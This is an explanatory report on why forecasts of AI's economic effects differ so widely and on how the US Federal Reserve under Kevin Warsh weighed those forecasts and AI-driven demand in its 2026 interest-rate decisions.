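# How Governments and Central Banks Have Acted on Conflicting Forecasts of AI's Economic Effects

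## Why estimates of AI's economic effect differ so widely

Forecasts of the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of how much the technology will add to a country's output and how many jobs it will change or remove, usually over about ten years. Economists at universities, investment banks and international organisations began to publish them soon after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Central banks need to judge how fast the economy can grow before inflation picks up, and budget offices need to estimate future tax revenue, but neither has had an agreed forecast of AI's effects to work from.

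The lowest widely cited estimate is that AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth in the United States. The highest conventional estimate is 3.4 points, and a few theoretical models yield growth of 18 or 30 per cent a year. Lane (2026), chief economist of the European Central Bank (ECB), remarked on the "extraordinary dispersion" of these conclusions in his speech *AI and the euro area economy*. Some of this dispersion reflects real disagreement about what AI will do, but a good deal of it arises because the estimates measure different things, in different places and over different periods.

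### What the estimates measure

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. If a firm buys computers and its staff then produce more per hour, labour productivity has risen, but TFP rises only if output has grown by more than the extra computers account for. Firms tend to invest more when a new technology makes it worthwhile, so the same advance in AI raises labour productivity more than TFP. *Miracle or Myth*, a 2024 OECD paper, forecasts that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth.

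Potential output is the most an economy can produce without pushing inflation up. It matters to central banks because faster growth adds little to inflation if AI has raised potential output by as much, but pushes inflation up if it has not. Faster productivity growth may also raise the neutral interest rate, the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Exposure is the share of jobs or tasks that AI could affect, whether by helping workers or replacing them, while displacement covers only jobs or tasks actually lost to AI. Many jobs can be exposed to AI even if few are lost, which is one reason forecasts of job losses vary as much as forecasts of growth.

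The most troublesome distinction is between the level of output and its growth rate. A one-off rise in the level might leave the economy 5 per cent larger than it would have been, after which it grows at its old pace. A lasting rise in the growth rate widens the gap between actual output and what it would have been every year. While businesses are still adopting a technology, nobody can tell the two apart in the statistics, because a 5 per cent gain spread over ten years looks like an extra half a percentage point of growth a year.

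*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), written for a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that AI will add 0.01 percentage points to US TFP growth in 2025 and about 0.2 points at the peak in 2032. The contribution then fades to less than 0.04 points once most businesses that can profit from AI are using it. Output is 1.5 per cent higher by 2035 and 3.7 per cent higher by 2075 than it would be without AI, but almost none of that gain comes from a permanent change in growth. Loose wording can make an estimate look ten times larger than it is. The Reuters headline *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* (2026) could be read as 4 points a year, but it refers to a gain of a little over 4 points across the whole decade, or about 0.4 points a year.

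### The range

The lowest estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), in which Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculates that AI will raise US TFP by at most 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. Most later work starts from his method. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use his formula with different inputs and get 0.68 points a year, about ten times his annual rate. Bergeaud (2024), in *The Past, Present and Future of European Productivity*, applies the method to the euro area. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, extend it industry by industry to seven large economies for the OECD.

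Two estimates from 2026 fall in the upper middle of the range. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, project AI's effect on 65 US industries and estimate that it could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Haskel and Corrado extrapolate from firms' investment in software, research and other intangible assets rather than use the task-based method. Their central estimate is that AI could add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. These figures come from a notice for a lecture by Haskel, published by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. The estimates in the table below from investment banks, consultancies and modellers of explosive growth come from Lane's speech and from *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a compilation by the economist Tom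 Cunningham (2025).

| Estimate | Published | Economy | Measure | Horizon | Points added per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2025 (draft 2024) | United States | TFP | 10 years | 0.07 at most |
| Arnon | September 2025 | United States | TFP | to 2035 | 0.15 on average |
| International Monetary Fund staff (in Cunningham) | April 2025 | Europe | productivity | 5 years | 0.2 |
| Bergeaud | 2024 | Euro area | TFP | 10 years | 0.29 |
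| ECB's Lane (in Reuters) | March 2026 | Euro area | productivity | 10 years | about 0.4 |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | Advanced economies | TFP | 10 years | 0.68 (range 0.07 to 1.24) |
| Filippucci and colleagues | 2026 | United States | TFP | 10 years | up to 0.9 |
| Haskel and Corrado | 2026 | United States; Europe | labour productivity | long run | up to 1; about 0.3 |
| Filippucci and colleagues (OECD) | 2025 | US and UK; Italy and Japan | labour productivity | 10 years | 0.4 to 1.3; 0.2 to 0.8 |
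| Goldman Sachs (in Lane) | March 2023 | United States | labour productivity | 10 years after wide adoption | 1.5 |
| McKinsey (in Lane) | June 2023 | World | labour productivity | to 2040 | up to 3.4, with other automation |
| Korinek and Suh (in Cunningham) | March 2024 | Model economy | output | 20 years to full automation | total growth of about 18% a year |
| Epoch AI (in Cunningham) | March 2025 | World | output | by 2035 | total growth of about 30% a year |

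Small differences in annual growth become large when they compound. An economy that would produce 100 units in its tenth year without AI would produce 100.7 with an extra 0.07 percentage points of growth a year, 116 with an extra 1.5 points, and about 140 with an extra 3.4 points.

The two high conventional figures need some discounting before they are compared with Acemoglu's. McKinsey's 3.4 points cover AI together with every other technology for automating work; for generative AI alone, Cunningham records a range of 0.1 to 0.6 points from the same firm. Goldman's 1.5 points apply to the ten years after businesses have widely adopted AI, whenever that period begins. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, which gives estimates for actual calendar years, forecasts a much smaller boost to US growth of 0.4 points by 2034. Jan Hatzius, the bank's chief economist, was nonetheless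 still citing the 1.5-point figure in Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *Five-Minute Brief* (2026).

Some of the estimates in the table depend on others. In 2024 economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, simulated an economy in which AI raises productivity growth by 1.5 points a year, and found output almost 30 per cent higher after a decade. They took the 1.5 points from Goldman and from a Brookings paper by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, so the BIS result is not a third independent estimate of a large effect.

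### Acemoglu's calculation, one input at a time

Acemoglu's method rests on Hulten's theorem, a result in growth theory. When one part of the economy becomes more efficient, total productivity rises by roughly that part's share of the economy multiplied by its cost saving. If tasks that make up 5 per cent of GDP become 10 per cent cheaper to perform, the economy gains about half a per cent. Applying this to AI takes four numbers:

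Gain in TFP = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of the cost of those tasks

Acemoglu estimates that about 20 per cent of the economy is exposed to AI and that 23 per cent of the exposed tasks will be worth automating within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. AI saves 27 per cent of labour costs on those tasks, and labour makes up 57 per cent of their total cost, so the overall saving on them is about 15 per cent. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 15 per cent gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 per cent over ten years. The 2024 draft gave 0.71 per cent and the published article 0.66. Acemoglu argues that this may be too high, because the experiments behind the 27 per cent figure tested easy tasks and AI should help less where good work depends on context. In the draft, this correction lowered the estimate to below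 0.53 per cent.

The arithmetic is transparent, so anyone can replace one input and leave the others alone.

| Input changed | Acemoglu's value | New value | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| Exposure, as in Arnon | 20% | 40% | 1.4% |
| Exposure, as in Aghion and Bunel | 20% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share worth automating, same authors | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Share worth automating, their upper limit | 23% | 80% | 2.5% |
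| Saving in labour costs, same authors | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Exposure 60%, share 50% and saving 40% together | as above | as above | 6.8% |

Changing any one input leaves the estimate far below Goldman's figure. Because the inputs are multiplied together, moderately raising three of them increases the estimate about tenfold. The result in the last row, spread over ten years, is Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year.

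Arnon's estimate of US exposure is double Acemoglu's because they read the same scores differently, not because they disagree about AI. Both rely on a study by Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks into five categories by how much of the work AI could do. One category covers tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 per cent, and for convenience the study also gave it a score of 0.5. Acemoglu read the score as "50 per cent of the work" and so excluded the whole category, since he counts a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it. Arnon used the original definition and gave the category a weight of 70 per cent. His reading seems to be the better one. Acemoglu's reading also led him to give the next category, tasks of which AI could do 90 to 99 per cent, a weight of 75 per cent, where Arnon uses 95. Together the two differences raise the estimate of US exposure from 20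 to 40 per cent.

Aghion and Bunel's 60 per cent is less well supported. It comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and it measures a share of tasks, which they assume is close to the share of GDP. Their higher cost saving also depends on including an experiment with programmers that Acemoglu excluded because the task was too narrow.

Their objection to the 23 per cent is much stronger. That number comes from a study of computer vision, the automatic analysis of images, at the prices of the time, and using it for a ten-year forecast amounts to assuming that AI will get no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel allow computing costs to fall by 22 per cent a year, which raises the share to about half within ten years. Even that now looks cautious. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a staff review from the US central bank (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate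 that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year. The standard exposure scores are also dated, because they describe what language models could do in 2023. Acemoglu's figure is therefore out of date on the two inputs that depend most directly on the technology, and updating either one would raise it.

### What the formula leaves open

Even if AI could do a task cheaply, it has no economic effect until a business uses it for that task. Filippucci and colleagues therefore model three scenarios, in which AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, at the pace of computers and the internet, or as fast as mobile phones. In these scenarios, between 30 and about 60 per cent of US firms use AI in their core business by 2034. Speed of adoption, along with somewhat more capable software in the faster scenarios, accounts for the whole range of the US estimate, from 0.4 to 1.3 points.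 Even current adoption is hard to measure. According to TechInformed, a trade publication, a Federal Reserve note on three surveys from late 2025 reported that about 18 per cent of American firms used AI, about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for work, and 78 per cent of the labour force worked for a firm that had adopted it. All three figures can be true because large firms employ most people and a firm may count as an adopter when only a few staff use a chatbot.

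Estimates also depend on the tasks that AI does badly or that people must still do. If production is a chain of steps, speeding up some of them leaves the slowest to limit output. Lane cites this "weakest link" constraint as the main reason the long-run effect might stay small. If AI does half the work on a project instantly while people do the other half at their old pace, the project takes half as long as before, and no further improvement in AI's half can shorten it.

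Estimates also differ on whether shifts between industries will raise or lower average growth. When AI makes legal advice cheaper, clients may buy so much more of it that law firms grow as a share of the economy, or they may buy about as much as before and spend the savings on restaurants and care homes, where AI does little. In the second case, slow-growing sectors make up more of the economy and pull down average growth, which economists call the Baumol effect. The OECD economists include this drag. In Arnon's estimate, the sectors most exposed to AI expand instead, which produces his small permanent gain.

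Estimates also depend on how long the gains take to appear. Lane cites work by Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and colleagues on the "productivity J-curve". Firms that take up a major new technology first spend money and staff time on retraining people and rearranging how they work. Statisticians count those hours, but they mostly do not count the better-organised firm that results, so measured productivity stalls or dips. The gains show up later, which gives a graph of productivity its J shape. Electricity is the standard precedent. Early electric factories kept their machines in rows along a central drive shaft, as in the days of water power. Engineers could rearrange the floor into an assembly line only in the 1910s, when small motors let each machine run by itself. Aghion and Bunel put the lag at about thirty years and, counting from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s, expect AI's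 gains within a few years. That forecast depends heavily on the starting date, since the same lag counted from ChatGPT would end in the 2050s.

The deepest disagreement is about AI's effect on research. Acemoglu's formula covers a fixed list of tasks that AI makes cheaper, so the extra growth stops once all of them have become cheaper. If AI also helps people find new ideas, the growth rate itself could rise. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive and that cognitive work is about 60 per cent of the economy, which gives a one-off gain of 18 per cent. If faster innovation also adds one percentage point a year to growth, output nearly doubles in twenty years, against 33 per cent growth in the official projection they use as a baseline. Korinek and Suh go further and consider a case in which machines take over every task within twenty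 years. Extra machines ordinarily bring diminishing returns because people have to work with them. Once machines can work without people, returns stop diminishing, the extra output pays for more machines, and growth reaches 18 per cent a year. Epoch AI, a research group, gets 30 per cent from a model that also includes spending on computing power, although its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not expect growth of that kind in the United States within ten years.

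The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* mainly objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the channels that matter most. This is fair as a criticism of his paper's title, but it does not provide a better estimate. There is now evidence that AI contributes to research. Carollo and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and the use of AI to speed up AI research. But most discoveries have to go through laboratories, trials and factories before they raise output. Aghion and Bunel give the example of an AI system that proposed millions of new materials, each of which someone must still test. Forecasts of explosive growth depend on how far research can avoid being limited by its weakest link, and no one has measured this.

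### The evidence by late 2026

Carollo and colleagues published their review on 12 November 2026, having finished most of the analysis in June. They find that spending on data centres has surged, that prices of some inputs, such as memory chips, have risen enough to lift headline inflation, and that AI use is growing fast although most firms use it lightly or not at all. AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far. US productivity growth rose from about 1.5 per cent a year before the pandemic to 2 per cent over the five years to 2025, according to Goldman Sachs' *What is the US economy's potential growth rate* (2025). The Federal Reserve economists think most of the change predates generative AI, but they expect that AI's productivity effects will eventually be large and persistent.

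Other evidence points the same way. Staff at the Bank of Canada, in *AI Paradox* (2026), contrast gains of 15 to 60 per cent in studies of particular tasks with national statistics that do not yet show those gains. In a survey by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), American executives reported that AI had made their firms more productive, but the researchers measured smaller gains than the executives perceived. The exception is the information sector, which includes software publishing and data processing and is where one would expect AI's effects to appear first. Productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026).

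These data rule out fewer forecasts than they seem to. A boom of several percentage points a year has not begun, but hardly anyone had forecast one by 2026. Goldman expected a measurable effect on US GDP only from 2027. Arnon, near the bottom of the range, has AI adding just 0.09 points in 2027. That is far too little to detect, because productivity growth routinely moves by half a point for other reasons. The J-curve makes the data even harder to interpret, since both a disappointing technology and a very good one would produce weak numbers in the early years.

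### When the choice of figure matters

Officials had to act before economists settled the dispute. Government budgets and interest-rate decisions rest on a baseline forecast, the central projection of the economy. Every baseline contains some assumption about AI, even if the forecasters only extend the trend and never mention AI. To tell whether the dispute mattered to a given decision, one has to know which figure for AI was in the forecast, what the government or central bank decided, and whether another figure from the published range would have led to a different decision with the rest of the forecast unchanged.

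The third question is the hardest, and the answer depends heavily on how far ahead policymakers are planning. Central banks set interest rates mainly with the next two or three years in mind, and nearly every estimate puts most of AI's contribution later than that. The timing of the gains and the investment boom can therefore matter more to them than the ten-year total. BIS staff warn in *AI and the global economy* (2026) that AI affects demand and supply at the same time, which makes it difficult to judge how close an economy is to its limits. Governments plan budgets over longer periods. Where a government has little fiscal headroom, the margin by which it is forecast to meet its own budget rules, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in annual growth may decide whether it meets them. In what he calls a very preliminary analysis, Arnon's group estimates that AI could cut US federal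 deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035, even though his growth estimate is one of the lowest in the table.

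## The US Federal Reserve: a chairman who expects a boom and a committee that raised rates

The Federal Reserve, or Fed, is the central bank of the United States. The law gives it two goals, maximum employment and stable prices, which the Fed defines as inflation of 2 per cent a year. Its main tool is the federal funds rate, a short-term interest rate that influences the rates on mortgages, business loans and credit cards. The Federal Open Market Committee sets a target range for that rate. Twelve members vote, and seven other presidents of regional Reserve Banks join the discussion without voting. The chairman has only one vote.

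In May 2026 the committee gained a chairman who had argued that AI would reduce inflation and allow lower interest rates. Four months later the committee raised rates, and he voted for the increase.

### From the case for cuts to a rate rise

Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011, argued in 2025 that AI would slow inflation. The Associated Press' *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026) explains his reasoning that AI would make the economy more efficient, so it could grow without worsening inflation and the Fed could lower rates. Trump and Warsh were both calling for rate cuts when the president chose Warsh to succeed Jerome Powell, according to BusinessWorld's *Fed minutes show officials grappling with policy split*. At their January meeting, some of Powell's colleagues already shared the optimism about a productivity boom.

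At Warsh's confirmation hearing, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked what would happen to policy if the surge in productivity did not arrive. Warsh replied that AI could greatly raise productivity and might ease inflation over time, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Reserve nominee Warsh says AI is reshaping the economy*. InvestmentNews' *For Kevin Warsh, all-powerful AI equals 'American Ingenuity'* reports that David Doyle, an economist at Macquarie Group, concluded from the hearing that Warsh expected strong gains in supply and more limited effects on demand. The argument for lower rates depends on that combination, because AI would not slow inflation if it raised spending as fast as capacity.

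Warsh first chaired the committee on 16 and 17 June. All twelve members voted to hold the rate at 3.5 to 3.75 per cent, and they dropped a phrase hinting at cuts from their public statement. On 17 June Warsh announced five task forces to review how the Fed works (Washington Examiner, *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed*, 2026). One studies productivity and jobs, including the effects of AI. On 29 July the committee held the rate again, but three members, Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, voted to raise it by a quarter of a point.

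In his Jackson Hole speech on 28 August, *In Our Time*, Warsh (2026) called AI potentially a new factor of production. He left open whether and when it will cause a sustained rise in productivity, and whether it will complement workers or compete with them. He did not cite AI as a reason to discount current inflation. The Fed's preferred measure, the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index, had risen 3.7 per cent in twelve months, and at an annual rate of 4.1 per cent over the latest six. Of the 199 categories in the index, 54 per cent had risen by more than 3 per cent in a year, compared with 32 per cent in the two decades before the pandemic. He said the Fed's main focus should be on prices.

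One principle in that speech fits poorly with his 2025 argument. He said the Fed observes only economic activity and has to infer changes in supply. Anyone who wants to cut rates because AI has enlarged the economy's capacity is therefore relying on something the Fed cannot observe directly.

On 16 September the committee voted unanimously to raise the rate by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75 and 4 per cent. According to EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026), Warsh's reasons were a strengthening economy, above-target inflation and geopolitical "hot spots", and he did not include AI among them. On 28 October the committee held the rate by ten votes to two, and both dissenters wanted another rise. Warsh gave a long speech on AI on 16 November. Two days later the Fed published its October minutes, in which almost all participants thought further rises would probably be appropriate.

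### Why faster productivity growth can lower rates or raise them

Alberto Musalem, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, made the fullest public case against cutting rates on the promise of AI. He takes part in the committee's discussions but had no vote in 2026. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem, 2026), a speech he gave in Reykjavik on 28 May, he described himself as an optimist about AI and did not name Warsh. He argued from standard theory, in which the effect of productivity on interest rates depends on how long the gains last and when people start to expect them.

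If a new tool lets firms produce 2 per cent more with the same staff, and no further gains follow, each unit costs about 2 per cent less to make, so firms can raise prices more slowly for a while. If households and businesses take time to raise their spending to match, the economy has spare capacity, and the central bank can lower rates until demand catches up. The argument for a cut is stronger if the gain is temporary, because people who expect their income to fall back will save part of the windfall, and the extra saving lowers the neutral rate.

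A lasting rise in growth works the other way. The textbook formula for the neutral rate is

r* = ρ + θ × g

Here g is the growth of consumption per person, ρ is the return people require for waiting when their income is not growing, and θ measures how strongly they prefer to spend evenly over time. When people expect to be much richer later, they want to spend some of that income now, so they borrow more or save less. Firms also want to invest more, because capital will earn more. Interest rates have to rise to keep total spending within what the economy can produce.

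If ρ is 0.5 per cent, θ is 1 and growth is 1.5 per cent a year, the neutral rate is 2 per cent after inflation, or 4 per cent in nominal terms when inflation is on target. If AI adds one percentage point to growth and people expect the faster pace to last, the neutral rate rises to 3 per cent after inflation, or 5 per cent nominal. With θ at 2, it would rise by two points instead of one. These values are only illustrative. With θ at 1, Acemoglu's figure of at most 0.07 points a year would barely change the neutral rate, while Goldman's 1.5 points, if the increase lasted, would raise it by the equivalent of six quarter-point moves.

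The formula leaves out factors that could offset this. Musalem notes that AI might displace workers, shift income from wages to the owners of capital and increase inequality. Wealthy people save a larger share of their income, so the neutral rate could fall even as growth rises. Nobody knows how strong that effect would be.

The remaining complication is that AI may raise demand before it raises capacity. Economists call information that changes behaviour before the event a "news shock", and Musalem thinks the promise of AI is one. In an economy that can produce 100 units and spends 100, firms that expect large gains from AI might spend 2 extra units this year on data centres, and households whose shares have risen might spend 1 more. Demand would then be 103, but capacity would not reach 103 for several years. In the meantime, some of the extra demand would go to imports, such as foreign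 chips, and the rest would push up domestic prices. This could happen even if every optimistic forecast of AI's eventual effect proved right.

Warsh said at Jackson Hole that AI probably accounted for more than half of the year's growth in business investment. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment supplied about 65 per cent of US growth over three quarters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers*). He added that the true share is probably somewhat smaller, because companies import many of the chips.

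### What each side can claim

Musalem concludes that the Fed should restrain the extra demand now. If the productivity gains arrive and inflation eases, it can cut rates, and if they never arrive, it will not have let inflation settle at a higher level. This is a good argument as long as tightening is easy to reverse. It is weaker if high rates put people out of work and they struggle to find jobs again. Musalem says little about that risk.

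The opposing argument is that if productivity follows a J-curve, the statistics may look ordinary for years after the economy's capacity has begun to change, and a central bank that waits for proof will have kept rates too high in the meantime. Musalem accepts that the evidence may lag. He also reports his staff's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that the United States was in a period of high productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026. Their method assumes that the economy switches between periods of fast and slow productivity growth and uses recent data to estimate which is more likely. Labour productivity had grown strongly in the middle of 2025, then slowed to 1.6 per cent in the fourth quarter and 0.8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

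The 25 per cent is an estimate of where the economy stood early in the year, not of the chance that AI will succeed. A method of this kind needs several strong quarters before its estimate changes much, and the J-curve would delay those quarters. Even a higher probability would not have settled the case for cuts, because lasting fast growth raises the neutral rate. Warsh's most ambitious claim about AI, which he repeated in November, is that it could "supercharge idea generation" and so keep growth well above its long-run average. Of all the forecasts, this gives the least support to low interest rates in the long run.

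Some advocates of lower rates also argue that cheap borrowing would speed up investment in AI and bring forward its productivity gains. Musalem grants that research and investment respond to the cost of finance, but he replies that the argument requires faith both in the technology and in the Fed's ability to meaningfully affect investment in it. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, says in Lichtenberg's article that AI-related demand is largely beyond the Fed's reach, so rate rises fall on small businesses and people with mortgages and car loans. If higher rates barely affect AI companies, lower rates would not speed up their investment much. But this is also a problem for Musalem, because raising rates to restrain the boom would then mostly hurt other borrowers rather than the firms causing it.

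### The 1990s and the 1970s

Supporters of lower rates, including Warsh, point to the late 1990s. Computers and the internet were raising productivity, and Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, recognised this before most of his colleagues. The committee did not raise rates even though the economy seemed to be growing faster than its potential, and inflation still fell.

Musalem accepts that account but adds that the Fed kept its rate above 5 per cent rather than cutting it to make room for the productivity gains. Optimists tend to leave this out. Core consumer price inflation, which excludes food and energy, fell from around 3 per cent towards 2 over the same period, and the Fed's rate after inflation was more than 3 per cent. In August 2026 the Fed's rate was at most 3.75 per cent and twelve-month inflation was 3.7, so the rate after inflation was roughly zero. Using the lower inflation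 that investors expected, it would have been higher, but still well below its level under Greenspan.

Other forces also pulled inflation down in the 1990s. The government's finances were improving, defence spending had fallen after the Cold War, trade was expanding, and a deep recession in Asia made commodities cheap. Musalem judges that such forces are now absent or reversed. The Fed did cut rates in 1998, but in response to a financial crisis that began in Asia, spread to Russia and Brazil and brought down the American hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. It began to raise them again within a year. Fed officials had a similar disagreement at the time, when two of Greenspan's colleagues, Larry Meyer and Al Broaddus, stressed that faster productivity growth would push interest rates up.

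The 1990s therefore support a narrower claim than Warsh made in 2025. They suggest that a central bank may hold off raising an already high rate when productivity is improving and inflation is falling. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, the Fed's inflation-adjusted rate was low and inflation was well above target.

Musalem cites the 1970s to show the danger of misjudging productivity growth. Fed officials then overestimated both productivity growth and the economy's potential, and they blamed rising prices on oil shocks and other forces outside their control. Inflation took hold. Paul Volcker's Fed eventually brought it down with very high interest rates and a severe recession. Rates stayed high long after inflation had begun to fall because people had stopped believing in the Fed's commitment to controlling it.

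The 1970s resemble 2026 in that a war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices while officials debated a productivity boom. An important difference is that in the 1970s people came to expect high inflation and built it into wages and prices. Musalem said in May that longer-term expectations had been creeping up, but at the June and July meetings most officials judged that they were still consistent with 2 per cent, and Warsh said at Jackson Hole that they were well anchored. The 1970s are better evidence of what happens when the Fed ignores inflation for years than of what would happen if it waited a few months.

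### How the committee weighed demand against supply

The Fed's minutes use words instead of numbers to show how many people, in a group of up to nineteen, held each opinion. The words run roughly from "a couple" and "a few" through "several", "some" and "many" to "most" and "almost all". The scale is vague, but it allows comparison between meetings. The table draws on the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, June 16–17, 2026* (2026) and *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, July 28–29, 2026* (2026), Reuters' *Fed policymakers divided over rate-hike logic in September, minutes show* (2026) and, for October, Lichtenberg.

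| Meeting | Decision | How participants weighed AI, demand and supply |
|---|---|---|
| 16–17 June | Hold at 3.5 to 3.75%, 12–0 | Most thought that growth above potential, partly from AI investment, could make inflation more persistent. Many expected AI to keep up the prices of technology and electricity. Some expected AI to lower costs and inflation eventually. |
| 28–29 July | Hold, 9–3 | Several thought AI had raised only certain consumer prices. Several others thought it was already pushing up prices more broadly, or soon would. A few found it too early to tell. Some expected an eventual gain in supply but differed on the timing. |
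| 15–16 September | Rise to 3.75 to 4%, unanimous | Many wanted insurance against stronger demand or new supply shocks. A couple said the rate should match a higher neutral rate. |
| 27–28 October | Hold, 10–2 | Many said AI building was straining supply and raising the prices of technology goods. Several saw the pressure spreading to other industries. |

In June, more participants worried about AI's effect on demand than mentioned its future effect on supply, and those who mentioned supply said that effect would take time. No participant at the June or July meeting favoured a rate cut. Participants were more evenly divided in July than in June. They disagreed over how far the AI boom had already raised prices, and long-run productivity estimates are little help with that question because it is about the present.

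Only "a couple" of participants in the September discussion gave the neutral-rate argument as their reason for supporting the rate increase. Others saw the increase as a precaution against energy and other price shocks, while a group readier to raise rates thought demand itself was becoming a problem. According to Reuters, officials agreed on a quarter of a point but disagreed about whether more increases would have to follow.

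Some of them had set out their thinking on AI months earlier. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, described three paths for the technology in a February speech in New York, among them a "jobless boom" in which AI and robots replace many workers while the economy grows, as Digital Watch's *Fed warns AI could trigger jobless boom and reshape labour market* reported. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, spoke on AI, productivity and policy the same day in San Jose, in a speech called *The AI Moment?*

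A week later Lisa Cook, also a governor, pointed to falling demand for programmers and higher unemployment among recent graduates as signs that a transition had begun, in *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel*. According to a summary by investingLive, she also said that if AI puts people out of work because their skills no longer match the jobs on offer, lower rates may do little for them and may push up inflation. The argument between Warsh and Musalem does not address this problem. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, had discussed AI and productivity in 2025, and Musalem lists him with Barr, Cook and Daly among colleagues who had taken up the subject. Barr, Cook and Jefferson all voted with Warsh to hold rates in June and July and to raise them in September, so the chairman was not outvoted by sceptics of his theory.

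### Borrowing to build AI

Over the same months the committee paid growing attention to how companies were financing the boom. In June it mostly discussed how much companies were raising, as they issued bonds and prepared to sell shares to pay for AI infrastructure. In July some participants identified the financing as a weakness in the financial system. They feared that if investors lowered their expectations of AI firms' long-term earnings, prices could fall across many assets and damage the institutions that had lent to the sector or invested in it. A few pointed out that companies were relying more on borrowing, including from regional banks and nonbank lenders. Fed staff reported that shares were expensive relative to interest rates, and by their measure more so than at any time in recent history except the dot-com bubble.

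By September, market participants were citing competition for capital from AI borrowers as one of several reasons why yields on US government bonds had risen, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee, September 15–16, 2026* (2026). Investors were also still demanding a wide premium to lend to the largest cloud-computing companies. In October, Fed officials warned about opaque financing and rapid growth in debt, according to ActionForex's *Fed Minutes Signal More Rate Hikes as AI Fuels Inflation* (2026).

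The bond market was behaving roughly as the neutral-rate theory predicts. In that theory, firms that expect high returns compete for savings and push up borrowing costs before those returns arrive. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same minutes also list the expected path of Fed policy, strong economic data, geopolitics and uncertainty over the Treasury's buyback programme as causes. The debt also gives the Fed a reason to be careful with rate rises. Several participants had noted in July that AI might disappoint and that a resulting fall in share prices would cut consumer spending.

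### The task force and the staff's three scenarios

Warsh told the Jackson Hole audience that the task forces' recommendations would have "no bearing on decisions we make in the current policy conjuncture". This is a good rule because it protects the rate decision from the suspicion that the AI industry is influencing the forecast. The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) names the three leaders of the group that covers AI: Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and leading scholar of economic growth who is on leave at the AI company Anthropic; and Asha Sharma, a Microsoft executive. All three have ties to firms that gain if officials expect a great deal from AI.

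The rule cannot keep AI out of the decision. In June the Fed's staff already expected the economy to grow slightly faster than its potential in 2027 and 2028, partly because of "persistently strong productivity growth" and continued AI investment. Every baseline forecast includes some assumption about AI, so if the task force does not supply one, the staff and the nineteen participants will, mostly without publishing a number. Warsh's statement is best read as a promise about who advises on interest rates for now. The task force's remit is to inform the Fed's policy judgements, so the promise must end at some point, and he has not said when.

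The task force held a conference in San Francisco on 16 November. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that technology executives described major productivity gains and Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's economic impact. Warsh opened the day with a speech more cautious than his earlier ones. He said productivity growth had been reasonably strong, but "it hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside".

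He also disclosed that the Fed's staff had begun to model what AI might do to the economy, and he outlined three scenarios, which Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes at length. (Warsh spoke of "super intelligence", or SI, the term that a presidential order now requires of federal agencies.)

- AI raises productivity, and workers and owners of capital share the gains. Growth stays above its long-run average and the country remains close to full employment.
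- Growth is equally strong by historical standards, but AI displaces workers faster than they can find new jobs, and unemployment rises above the level that the Fed regards as full employment.
- AI disappoints. Investors lower their expectations, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises more noticeably. The economy recovers in time, "but without the productivity gains".

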